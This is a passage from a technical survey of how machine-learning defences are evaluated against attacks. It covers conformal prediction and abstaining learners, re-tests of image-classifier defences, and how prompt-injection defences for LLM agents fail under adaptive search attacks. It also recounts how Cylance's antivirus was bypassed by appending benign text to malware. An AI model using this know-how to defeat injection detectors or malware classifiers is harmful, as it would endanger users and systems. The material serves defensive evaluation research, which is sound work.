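Here $c$ is how fast the correct label's score rises with attack strength, and $g$ is the density of scores near the threshold. Coverage therefore stays close to the target over a window of attack strengths. If the defender calibrates on the attack that adds 1 and accepts coverage from 88% to 92%, the window runs from 0.88 to 1.11. Qian and Xing's theorem has the same form. Calibrating on a stronger attack moves the window towards stronger attacks without changing its length. Their formula for the length gives half the correct value in this example, because they count the difference between the two strengths twice in the proof.

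They tested the theory on four image datasets with the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack described earlier. The table shows results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target and calibration at 8 pixel steps.

| Attack strength in training | Coverage, attack of 2 | Coverage, attack of 8 | Coverage, attack of 14 | Labels per set, attack of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
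| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

When the real attack matches the calibration attack, coverage is within 1.5 points of the target for every model. In the first two rows, coverage also falls as the attack gets stronger, as predicted. The last two rows contradict the theory, although Qian and Xing describe all their results as agreeing with it. Those models lose about 20 points of coverage when the attack is weaker than expected. Calibrating on a stronger attack also lowers their coverage. For the model trained at strength 16, coverage against an attack of strength 10 falls from 92.2% when calibrated at 8 to 87.1% when calibrated at 16.

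The likely cause is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, in which a network's own single-step attacks produce images that are easy to classify. That would explain sets of only 1.1 labels under a fairly strong attack. The network has learned to handle images altered in one particular way and does worse on images closer to natural ones. For these models, calibrating on a strong attack is not a safe choice. The experiments used no clean images for calibration or testing. They also included no multi-step attacks, which could lower coverage further within the same budget.

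*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested three conformal methods against stronger, multi-step attacks. On ordinary networks, the methods kept their coverage only with sets containing nearly all 10 labels of CIFAR-10 or all 100 of CIFAR-100. On clean images, the sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels. With adversarially trained networks, the sets under attack shrank to 2.5 and 14.3 labels.

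MART, a refinement of adversarial training, improved accuracy under attack on all four datasets that Liu and colleagues tested, but it also enlarged the prediction sets on all four. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss that discourages the network from spreading its probability over many labels, which made the sets smaller.

### Any change within a budget

A defender who doesn't know the attack may still know a limit $r$ on the size of the perturbation $e$. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, distinguish two goals in this situation. For a prediction set $C$, the worst-case goal is

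$$P\big(y \in C(x + e) \text{ for every } e \text{ with } \|e\| \le r\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The weaker goal is $P(y \in C(x+e)) \ge 1 - \alpha$, where the noise $e$ is drawn from a fixed distribution, independently of the image. Adding this noise amounts to applying a fixed perturbation function, so calibrating on one noisy copy of each image would be enough to meet this goal.

Ghosh and colleagues give a stricter algorithm for the weaker goal. It draws many perturbations of each calibration image, takes a high quantile of the scores for each image, and then takes a high quantile of those values across all images. To reach 90% coverage, for example, it can cover 94.7% of the perturbations for 95% of the images. But an attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation may find one in the remaining 5.3%, so protecting against such an attacker requires the worst-case goal.

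If no perturbation within the budget can raise the score by more than a known amount $M$, the defender can get this guarantee simply by calibrating on clean data and adding $M$ to the threshold $\tau$. Whenever the clean score is at most $\tau$, the attacked score is at most $\tau + M$, so the label stays in the set. This holds even if the attacker knows the threshold, the calibration data and the test image. In the worked example, protecting against any attack that raises the score by up to 2 requires a threshold of 3.28 and gives 6.5 labels per clean input, the same as calibrating on the strongest attack. In practice, $M$ comes from a proof that must hold for every image, so it is usually larger than the increase any real attack achieves.

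Gendler and colleagues obtained such an $M$ in 2021 through randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many copies of the image with added random noise. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average of a score between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. Moving the image by a distance $r$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(\bar{s})$ by at most $r/\sigma$, so $M = r/\sigma$.

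Yan and colleagues found a flaw in this guarantee. The average over all possible noise has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, and the proof ignored the estimation error. Bounding that error for every calibration example would not work, because with 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence in each, the chance that all the bounds hold at once is about 0.005%. Yan and colleagues instead use the average over 256 noisy copies as the score itself. Each example gets fresh noise, so the scores remain iid and calibration works as usual. The defender then has to allow for estimation error only at the test input.

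By Hoeffding's inequality, that allowance is 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold formula includes it twice, so with $r = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a calibrated threshold above about 0.64 includes every label in the prediction set. In the tests, Gendler and colleagues' scores with the corrected guarantee produced sets containing all 10 labels of CIFAR-10, all 100 of CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 of ImageNet.

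Yan and colleagues made the sets useful by transforming the scores so that few examples score close to the threshold, which means that raising it enlarges the sets less. The average set then had 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10, 18.3 on CIFAR-100 after additional training designed for this purpose, and 59 on ImageNet with a sharper bound on the estimation error. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.8 but took sixteen times the computation.

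The budget in these tests is tiny, a total distance of 0.125. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, it moves each by about half a step on the 255-step scale. An attack that moves each number by 8 steps covers a distance of 1.74, fourteen times the budget. In a preliminary trial, Qian and Xing found that Gendler and colleagues' method lost its coverage under an attack of that size on CIFAR-100.

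### Changes from a declared list

A budget suits attackers who must keep their changes small. People who want a particular decision from a model may face other limits, such as the cost of changing what the model sees. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, have the defender declare a list $\mathcal{D}$ of possible perturbation functions. Each calibration example then gets the highest score that any function on the list can produce:

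$$S_i = \sup_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} s(\Delta(x_i), y_i).$$

The threshold is the usual quantile of these scores. Since $S_i$ depends only on example $i$, the scores remain exchangeable, and with probability at least 90% the set contains the correct label under every function on the list at once. The attacker must use a function on the list but can choose it after seeing the test input and the threshold. The guarantee would cover Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, whose best changes depend on the filter's threshold, if the list contained his best response to every possible threshold.

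If the data are iid, Csillag and colleagues also show how much coverage can vary depending on which calibration examples are drawn. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage is at least 86.1% with 95% confidence. A single known attack is the special case where the list has one entry.

The table shows results for spammers and for students who want to avoid a prediction that they will drop out. Both groups maximize their benefit minus the cost of the changes they make. "Refitted" models were repeatedly retrained on the altered data.

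| Task and model | Coverage, standard method | Coverage, list method | Added labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, ordinary model | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Dropout, refitted model | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam, ordinary model | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam, refitted model | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

A spam filter has only two labels. If the standard sets averaged a little under one label, an increase of 1.06 means that nearly every new set contained both labels and so could not help sort email. Refitting the model first makes this increase much smaller.

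Attackers may also use an attack that isn't on the list. Csillag and colleagues show that the resulting loss of coverage is at most the distance between the distribution of altered inputs and the closest distribution produced by a listed attack. This bound is nearly useless for deterministic changes, because two rules that move an input to slightly different places count as entirely different. In their experiments, prediction sets calibrated for attackers who searched for a given number of rounds also kept their coverage against attackers who searched for fewer. They generally lost coverage against attackers who searched for more, unless the calibration had allowed for so many rounds that further search changed little.

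### Seeing the test inputs before answering

None of these guarantees covers the attacker who keeps repeating one mistake. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any test inputs. It assumes two labels and a correct labelling rule $f$ that belongs to a known class of classifiers and is the same in training and testing. The VC dimension $d$ measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

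Unlike an ordinary classifier, the learner may abstain instead of guessing on inputs that resemble nothing in training. It also receives the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding where to abstain, so it can reject inputs that look suspicious only as a group.

Suppose the correct rule labels a number positive if it lies in some unknown interval, and all the training examples are negative. The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples (or beyond the outermost ones), but the learner can't tell which gap. The learner can abstain on all test inputs in any gap that contains more than $k$ of them, and answer "negative" everywhere else. Since the interval lies within a single gap, the learner makes at most $k$ errors wherever the attacker puts the test inputs.

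The general algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the $n$ labelled training examples. Since $f$ is in the class, $h$ can fit them all.
2. Search the class for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the $n$ test inputs, counting only those not yet refused.
3. If there is one, refuse every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.
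4. If there is none, answer with $h$ on everything that remains.

The correct rule $f$ is one of the candidates in step 2 because it agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ still made errors on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would qualify as $c$ and the algorithm could not have stopped. So $h$ makes errors on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. This argument uses no probability and no assumption about the source of the test inputs, so the bound holds whether or not the attacker committed in advance.

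A learner could also avoid errors by refusing everything, so the proof must limit wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of natural inputs. The algorithm never refuses a training example, and natural test inputs come from the same distribution $P$ as the training examples. Each round refuses more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds, and $h$ and a limited number of other classifiers determine the refused region. A region that simple is unlikely to miss all $n$ training examples and still contain many fresh natural ones. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of natural inputs that the learner would refuse is at most

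$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2 2n + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means fewer errors but more wrongful refusals. Balancing the two gives the same upper bound for both, $\epsilon^* = \sqrt{(2d/n)\log_2 2n} + (1/n)\log_2(1/\delta)$.

### A fixed distribution and an unrestricted attacker

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse the algorithm in two settings. In the first, the test inputs are drawn iid from a distribution $Q$. An attacker may choose $Q$ knowing $f$, $P$ and the algorithm, but he is non-adaptive because he doesn't know the training sample. In the second, $n$ test inputs are drawn from $P$, and an attacker who has seen them, the training sample and $h$ can replace any number of them with any inputs. With high probability over the natural data, the guarantee holds for every possible replacement at once. Blanc and colleagues use the same order of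 quantifiers for adaptive adversaries.

The table gives the limits at 95% confidence for $d = 2$, the VC dimension of intervals.

| Setting | Quantity | $n = 10{,}000$ | $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs iid from $Q$ | Errors on future draws from $Q$ | 26% | 3.1% |
| Inputs iid from $Q$ | Refusals on future draws from $P$ | 13% | 1.5% |
| Attacker chooses inputs | Errors in the batch | 7.6% | 0.9% |
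| Attacker chooses inputs | Refusals of natural test inputs | 7.6% | 0.9% |

The limits are looser in the first setting because they apply to inputs the learner has not seen yet. In the second setting, an attacker who sends one mistake 10,000 times can cause at most 760 errors, compared with about 9,950 against the earlier classifier with a 2% error rate.

The learner may refuse any number of the attacker's own inputs. If the attacker replaces the whole batch with nonsense, refusing all of it may be the right response. If he replaces 30% of the batch, the learner refuses at most that 30% plus the limit for natural inputs.

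### What the learner pays

Both limits shrink like $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms. When training and test data share a distribution, the error of an ordinary classifier shrinks like $d/n$. Halving either limit therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. With $n = 10{,}000$, the bound exceeds 100% once $d$ reaches 350, so it guarantees nothing for deep networks, whose $d$ is far larger.

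Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can beat the slower rate for all classes, even when $Q$ is fixed. Their proof uses distributions $P$ and $Q$ that the learner may know completely, so fixing the attack in advance doesn't restore the faster rate. The learner still lacks labels for inputs from $Q$. A defender who knows the attacker's perturbation function can apply it to labelled examples and train on the results, which gives the faster rate on $D_A$ if some classifier in the class fits the altered data.

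Against an unrestricted attacker, the learner needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ training examples and as many test inputs to keep errors and wrongful refusals to $\epsilon$. It can't answer until it has the whole batch of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method daily on images that a platform has already accepted, and flagging the refusals for inspection.

The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one errs on a share $\eta$ of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors and wrongful refusals both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% for $\eta = 2\%$.

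An ordinary training routine can do the search in step 2. The learner builds an artificial dataset with $n+1$ copies of each training example, labelled by $h$, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the label opposite to $h$'s. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the one that disagrees most with $h$ on the test inputs while agreeing on all the training examples, because a single disagreement on a training example adds $n+1$ errors, more than disagreeing on every test input could remove. With $\epsilon = 7.6\%$, the algorithm needs at most 14 such searches. However, the routine must find the classifier with the fewest errors even when no classifier fits the data perfectly, which is computationally hard in general, even for linear classifiers.

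A variant that uses no labels looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. Its guarantee is nearly the same, but it needs a more powerful training routine and may refuse more inputs than necessary.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified form of this variant on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, an attacker took one image that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. These copies made up half the test set. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing the test inputs, misclassified all of them. The simplified method trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and refused to classify the images that looked most like test images. At a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on the test set and a low refusal rate on natural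 letters. The theorem doesn't cover this method, because it runs only one round of the variant and uses an ordinary classifier in place of the exact search. Near-copies of eight images are also easy to detect.

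## Defences tested with fixed and with adaptive attacks

Most defences come without a proof, so their developers test them on attacks. The cheapest test uses a static attack set, a collection of attack inputs that someone made once and others reuse. A low success rate on such a set can overstate a defence in two ways. Let $h$ be the defended model, $A$ the perturbation function behind the static set and $A'$ the one an attacker uses later. Write $R$ for the true error rate under an attack and $\hat{R}$ for the measured rate. Then

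$$R(h, A') - \hat{R}(h, A) = \underbrace{R(h, A') - R(h, A)}_{\text{change of attack}} + \underbrace{R(h, A) - \hat{R}(h, A)}_{\text{tuning and chance}}.$$

Tuning matters because developers usually see the attacks before they finish the defence and keep the version that does best, but it can explain only moderate errors in the measured rates. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which language models carry out simulated tasks such as booking travel, has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). If the cases were independent and developers tried 100 versions of a defence, all 100 measured rates would be within 8.1 percentage points of their true values, by Hoeffding's inequality. If only the 97 tasks count as independent, the margin is roughly 21 points.

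The effect of changing the attack has no such limit, because it does not depend on the number of test cases. In the two-feature example, the same rule was wrong on 1.3% of inputs from one distribution and 91% of inputs from another.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. The attacker adapts to the trained model or to its responses. As long as the attacker treats each test input separately, the measured error rate is as precise as it is for a static set. Like a static test, an adaptive test measures error on one shifted distribution, but the attacker has chosen that distribution to hurt this particular defence.

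### Thirteen defences that had mostly passed adaptive tests

In 2017 almost no developers tested a defence with an attack designed for it. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, using known techniques and full knowledge of each model. The table shows six results on CIFAR-10; attack budgets differ between rows.

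| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |

Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, shows most clearly how much a fixed attack overstates a defence. The underlying network was 42.5% accurate under attack. Adding the defence raised accuracy to 63.4% under an attack that ignored it, an apparent gain of 20.9 points. The gain fell to about 14.5 points under the developers' own adaptive attack and to 1.4 in the re-test.

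Tramèr and colleagues call an attacker "oblivious" if he knows the underlying network completely but chooses his perturbation function without regard to the defence. This is not quite what statisticians mean by the word.

Extra knowledge cannot lower an attacker's best success rate, so a weak adaptive test can often be recognised by comparing its results with those of a non-adaptive attack. On one adversarially trained network, the adaptive attack on mixup inference did hardly better than the oblivious one, and ME-Net's developers reported two adaptive attacks that did much worse than a standard attack. These results suggested weak attacks rather than strong defences.

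The effort put into an attack also matters. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity stopped the attack after 10 steps. Taking larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 of them cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack cut it to zero.

Weak tests can also hide that a defence makes a model less robust. Adversarial training alone gave ME-Net's architecture over 40% accuracy under attack, but adding the ME-Net defence lowered this to 32%. The k-winners-take-all defence removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

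The thirteen defences are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas, though they did so before knowing the results. Even if the sample had been random, thirteen failures out of thirteen would show with 95% confidence only that at least 79% of such defences fail.

### Defences that adjust to each input

Some defences clean up each input or adjust the model when the input arrives. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, where "adaptive" describes the defence, not the attacker. Most of the developers had used attacks computed on the underlying network, without the clean-up or adjustment. The re-test used attacks suited to each defence.

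| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Re-tested accuracy | Same network without the defence | Computing time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Attacking the attack (HD) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
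| Latent-distribution training (ATLD+) | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 pixel steps, except those for closed-loop control, which use a budget of 2. The first figure for closed-loop control is from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the developers' test.

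The defences' reported accuracy averaged 59.9%, but fell to 37.5% when they were re-tested. The same networks without the defences averaged 33.3%. The apparent gain shrank from 26.6 points to 4.2, and nearly all of the remaining gain came from score-based purification. That defence kept about half its reported accuracy, although its underlying network had no robustness of its own.

Five of the underlying networks were already robust, and no defence improved any of them. Four did slightly worse with a defence added, but only AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points exceeds the 4.3-point margin of error for 1,000 images, the number used in most of the tests. The five robust networks kept 49% to 67% accuracy under strong attacks, while ordinary networks fell to zero, so robust training held up much better than the added defences.

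AID-purifier still improved accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The network alone had 10.5% accuracy under attack. With the defence, it had 62.0% under attacks computed on the network alone, 29.1% under an attack on the full system, and 25.0% when that attack ran longer. The gain under the longer attack was just over a quarter of the gain under attacks computed on the network alone. Ordinary adversarial training can reach over 40% on the same data.

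Some of the overstatement came from weak fixed attacks rather than from failing to adapt. The standard software for computing attacks returns the clean image when an attack fails. SODEF's developers ran it on an already robust network and tested SODEF on the output, so more than half of the "attacked" images were clean. In Croce and colleagues' reproduction, SODEF had 60.9% accuracy on such images and 52.2% when every image carried a strong perturbation. Both attacks were computed on the network without the defence, so a better fixed attack was enough to reveal this part of the overstatement.

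### Retraining on the attacked batch

A defender can also wait for a whole batch of test inputs and retrain the model on it before answering, which gives the defender the last move. This resembles Goodfellow's proposal for a model that keeps changing after deployment. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a setting in which the attacker sees the clean test inputs, the training data, the original model and the retraining algorithm, but not the random numbers used in retraining. The attacker alters the batch, the defender retrains on it, and only accuracy on that batch counts. This attacker may adapt to the drawn sample as well as to the model.

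Chen and colleagues report breaking an earlier defence that updates the model for each input. They also tested URejectron, the unlabelled variant of Goldwasser and colleagues' abstaining learner, on photographs of traffic signs. It worked as intended against one transfer attack, but it failed to reject images made with another algorithm and made many errors on them. It also rejected harmless images that were slightly brighter than usual. The theorem about abstention still holds, because it covers classes far simpler than deep networks, but the experiment shows that a test's result can depend heavily on which fixed attack the tester picks.

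Their own defence combines adversarial training with retraining that makes the model represent training and test images in similar ways. Against the strongest attacks they could devise, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.06% to 53.53%. This 12.5-point gain is the best result described here for a test-time method on an already robust network, but the method takes a great deal of computation. Its developers also designed the attacks, and the 2020 re-tests showed how easily developers can underestimate an attacker.

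### Twelve defences for language models

A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a language model reads, such as an email, to make the model act for the attacker instead of the user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against injections or jailbreaks. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

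Eight of the defences were tested on 80 AgentDojo cases. The static attack used one template throughout. The adaptive attack was an automated search that could query the defended model up to 800 times per case and learn from its responses. The table gives success rates for the template and then the search, and omits MetaSecAlign, which is itself a trained model.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
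|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 28% / 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 25% / 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 31% / 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 1% / 61% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 33% / 82% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 23% / 95% |

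PIGuard stopped every template attack on Gemini but only 29% of the attacks that succeeded under search. On the other two models it stopped 35% and 39%. This was the most consistent benefit in the table, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time in its developers' static test and 96% of the time when they were search-based. The attacks on the other four defences used different benchmarks. They succeeded at least 96% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and they always bypassed Data Sentinel.

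The template test did not always make defences look effective. Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text in a prompt so that the model will not follow instructions inside it, barely helped Gemini. Nasr and colleagues mention static success rates as low as 1% for prompting defences, but that figure comes from adding spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, against which the template succeeded only 5% of the time without spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini the template never worked, even without a defence, so the test could not show whether any defence helped.

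A single injection template has the same weakness as a single random pattern added to every image. It gives only one sample of how an attacker might word an injection, however many cases it covers.

The search had many more tries than the template, feedback from the model and, in some tests, knowledge of the defence. Against MELON on Llama, the template succeeded 23% of the time, a search without knowledge of the defence 76%, and a search with full knowledge 95%. Extra tries and feedback together added 53 points, and knowledge of the defence added another 19. Measuring the effects of tries and feedback separately would require a control with hundreds of varied attacks, all written in advance and sent regardless of the model's responses.

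Feedback may have helped the search little on Gemini. The search generated eight candidates per round and, when it succeeded without a defence in place, needed a median of 13 queries, so it typically had feedback from only about one round. Much of its advantage over the template may come from using new wording for each case.

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with people in a contest that had over 500 participants. On the 29 scenarios used for the comparison, the participants together broke all 29, the search broke 69%, and the best individual who tried them all broke 75%. But a defence that eventually fails can still make each attempt less likely to succeed. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 69% of the time without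 the defence and 4% of the time with it. With 500 attempts, the attacker would beat MELON 87% of the time. Other defences showed no such benefit, and on four of six models a larger share of submissions succeeded against spotlighting than against no defence.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plans the model's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because injections were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore do not show that every kind of defence fails. The researchers also note that planning ahead suits only some tasks and makes the system less useful.

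### Evaluations from 2026

Later studies mostly agree that static tests overstate how well defences work. *PIArena* (2026) found that an attack that responds to feedback succeeded significantly more often than static attacks against nearly all the defences tested. It also found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others, so even testing on a different static set can reveal their weaknesses.

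*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% for defences with low static rates, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The two rates are hard to compare because the static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests, to save money, used 40 of them that were known to be vulnerable. If an attack broke 20 of those 40 but could break none of the other 380, its success rate over all the cases would be about 5%.

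*AutoDojo* (2026) found that its adaptive attack restored substantial success against most of the defences that had suppressed a static attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so every defence appeared highly effective against it. The paper also describes CaMeL and another defence, ROPE, as immune to reworded injections if their policies are correct, because both track where information comes from.

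This immunity does not cover mistakes in the policies or other routes of attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes testing CaMeL and a similar system, Progent, against an attacker who knows the policy and can also target the people who approve the model's actions. It describes the outcome of a strong test of this kind as unknown.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Zero leaks in that many independent draws from one distribution would put the leak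 rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence. These attacks were not independent, because the attacker learned from earlier failures. The result is therefore strong evidence that the filter works against this attacker, but it gives no such bound for a better one. The filter also had an easier task than most defences, because an application can be given the exact secrets it must protect.

### The case for a fixed set

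A static attack set is easy to rerun and tests every defence on the same inputs, whereas the results of adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill and effort. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Nasr and colleagues later automated much of the work for language models, but they warn that their attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences.

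If a fixed set of attacks often succeeds against a defence, the defence is bad, because an adaptive attacker can use the same attacks. A low success rate is not enough to show that the defence works.

A fixed set of attacks can estimate the risk correctly if the attacker cannot react. Someone who sends the same text to thousands of systems and never learns which ones it fooled is a non-adaptive adversary. The relevant error rate is the one under this attacker's perturbation function, and the rate after 800 tailored queries would greatly overstate the danger. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

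The estimate is valid only if the test attacks are a fair sample of the ones the system will face and the developers have not tuned the defence on them. The 2017 competition came close to meeting the second condition by keeping its final images secret. Developers of language-model defences could do the same by freezing a defence and then collecting new attacks from people who know nothing about it.

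### What a sound report states

A success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew, how many tries he had, and whether he fixed the attack before the defence existed. The results for MELON on Llama, where the undefended rates were 35% for the template and 100% for the search, could be reported like this:

| Attack | Fixed before the defence? | What the attacker knew about the defence | Tries per case | Success rate |
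|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Yes | Nothing | 1 | 23% |
| Search | No | Only the responses | Up to 800 | 76% |
| Search | No | The paper and the code | Up to 800 | 95% |

Testers who run several attacks should count a case as broken if any of them breaks it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, reporting them separately gives 50% accuracy for each, but an attacker who uses whichever attack works on each image reduces accuracy to 0%. The count should also include the static attack. In *AutoDojo*, the adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than the static one, especially against weak defences, so neither success rate alone measured the worst case.

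The report should also say whether the defence has changed since the test. If a developer repairs a weakness that an adaptive attack exposed and then reruns the same attack, they are testing the new defence against a fixed set of attacks.

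## What malware and phishing attackers have been seen to do

The attackers in the tests above were researchers, contestants or programs that researchers wrote. Criminals rarely see a detector's parameters, and they often lose something when an attempt fails. Little has been published about their attacks on machine-learning systems. The two best-documented cases are an antivirus product that researchers defeated with one fixed alteration, and a month of phishing pages from a commercial detector's logs.

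### One addition to every malicious file

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, announced a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. They took text from a harmless program and added the same text to every malicious file, leaving the malicious code unchanged. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), they tried this on ten leading malicious programs and then on 384 others from online collections. About 84% of the files passed as harmless. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545 on a scale from −1,000 (worst) to 1,000.

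This attack is a simple perturbation function that adds a fixed text to each malicious file and leaves other files unchanged. The change to one file does not depend on any other file. If the researchers chose the text before they chose the 384 files, and the files were independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points for the success rate.

Published success rates vary more than sampling error would explain. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers' claim that the bypass worked on all ten leading malware programs and close to 90% of the 384 files. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% but adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. Malware comes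 in families of similar files, so the 384 files may amount to far fewer independent samples. Even with only 40 unrelated families, the margin of error would be about 21 points, too small to explain the gap between 84% and 50%. The two sides probably tested different files or counted success differently.

The researchers adapted the attack to the model but not to the individual files. They bought a copy of the product, studied which features it used and how it weighed them, and could read the score it gave each file, so they could search in private for as long as they liked. Once they had the text, using it required no contact with the victim's copy and, as CERT/CC noted, no skill. After one person has adapted an attack to the model, many others can use it as a fixed attack.

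SecurityWeek reported that Skylight published its findings without giving the vendor a chance to patch the product first, though it withheld some details to prevent abuse. BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated only one of the product's components, in certain circumstances. Skylight had run the altered files on a machine protected by the product, and the product did not stop them.

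By July 21, three days after the announcement, the vendor had begun sending out a fix. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company normally retrained its models only about every six months, so a criminal who had found the same text and kept it secret might have used it for much longer.

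CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the researchers' text and make similar tricks harder to find, but doubted that it covered all of them. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room for such tricks. The fix lowered the error rate under one perturbation function, but CERT/CC doubted that it protected against all the others. CISA's alert the next day, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), pointed users to CERT/CC's recommended workarounds, which include a second layer of detection elsewhere on the network.

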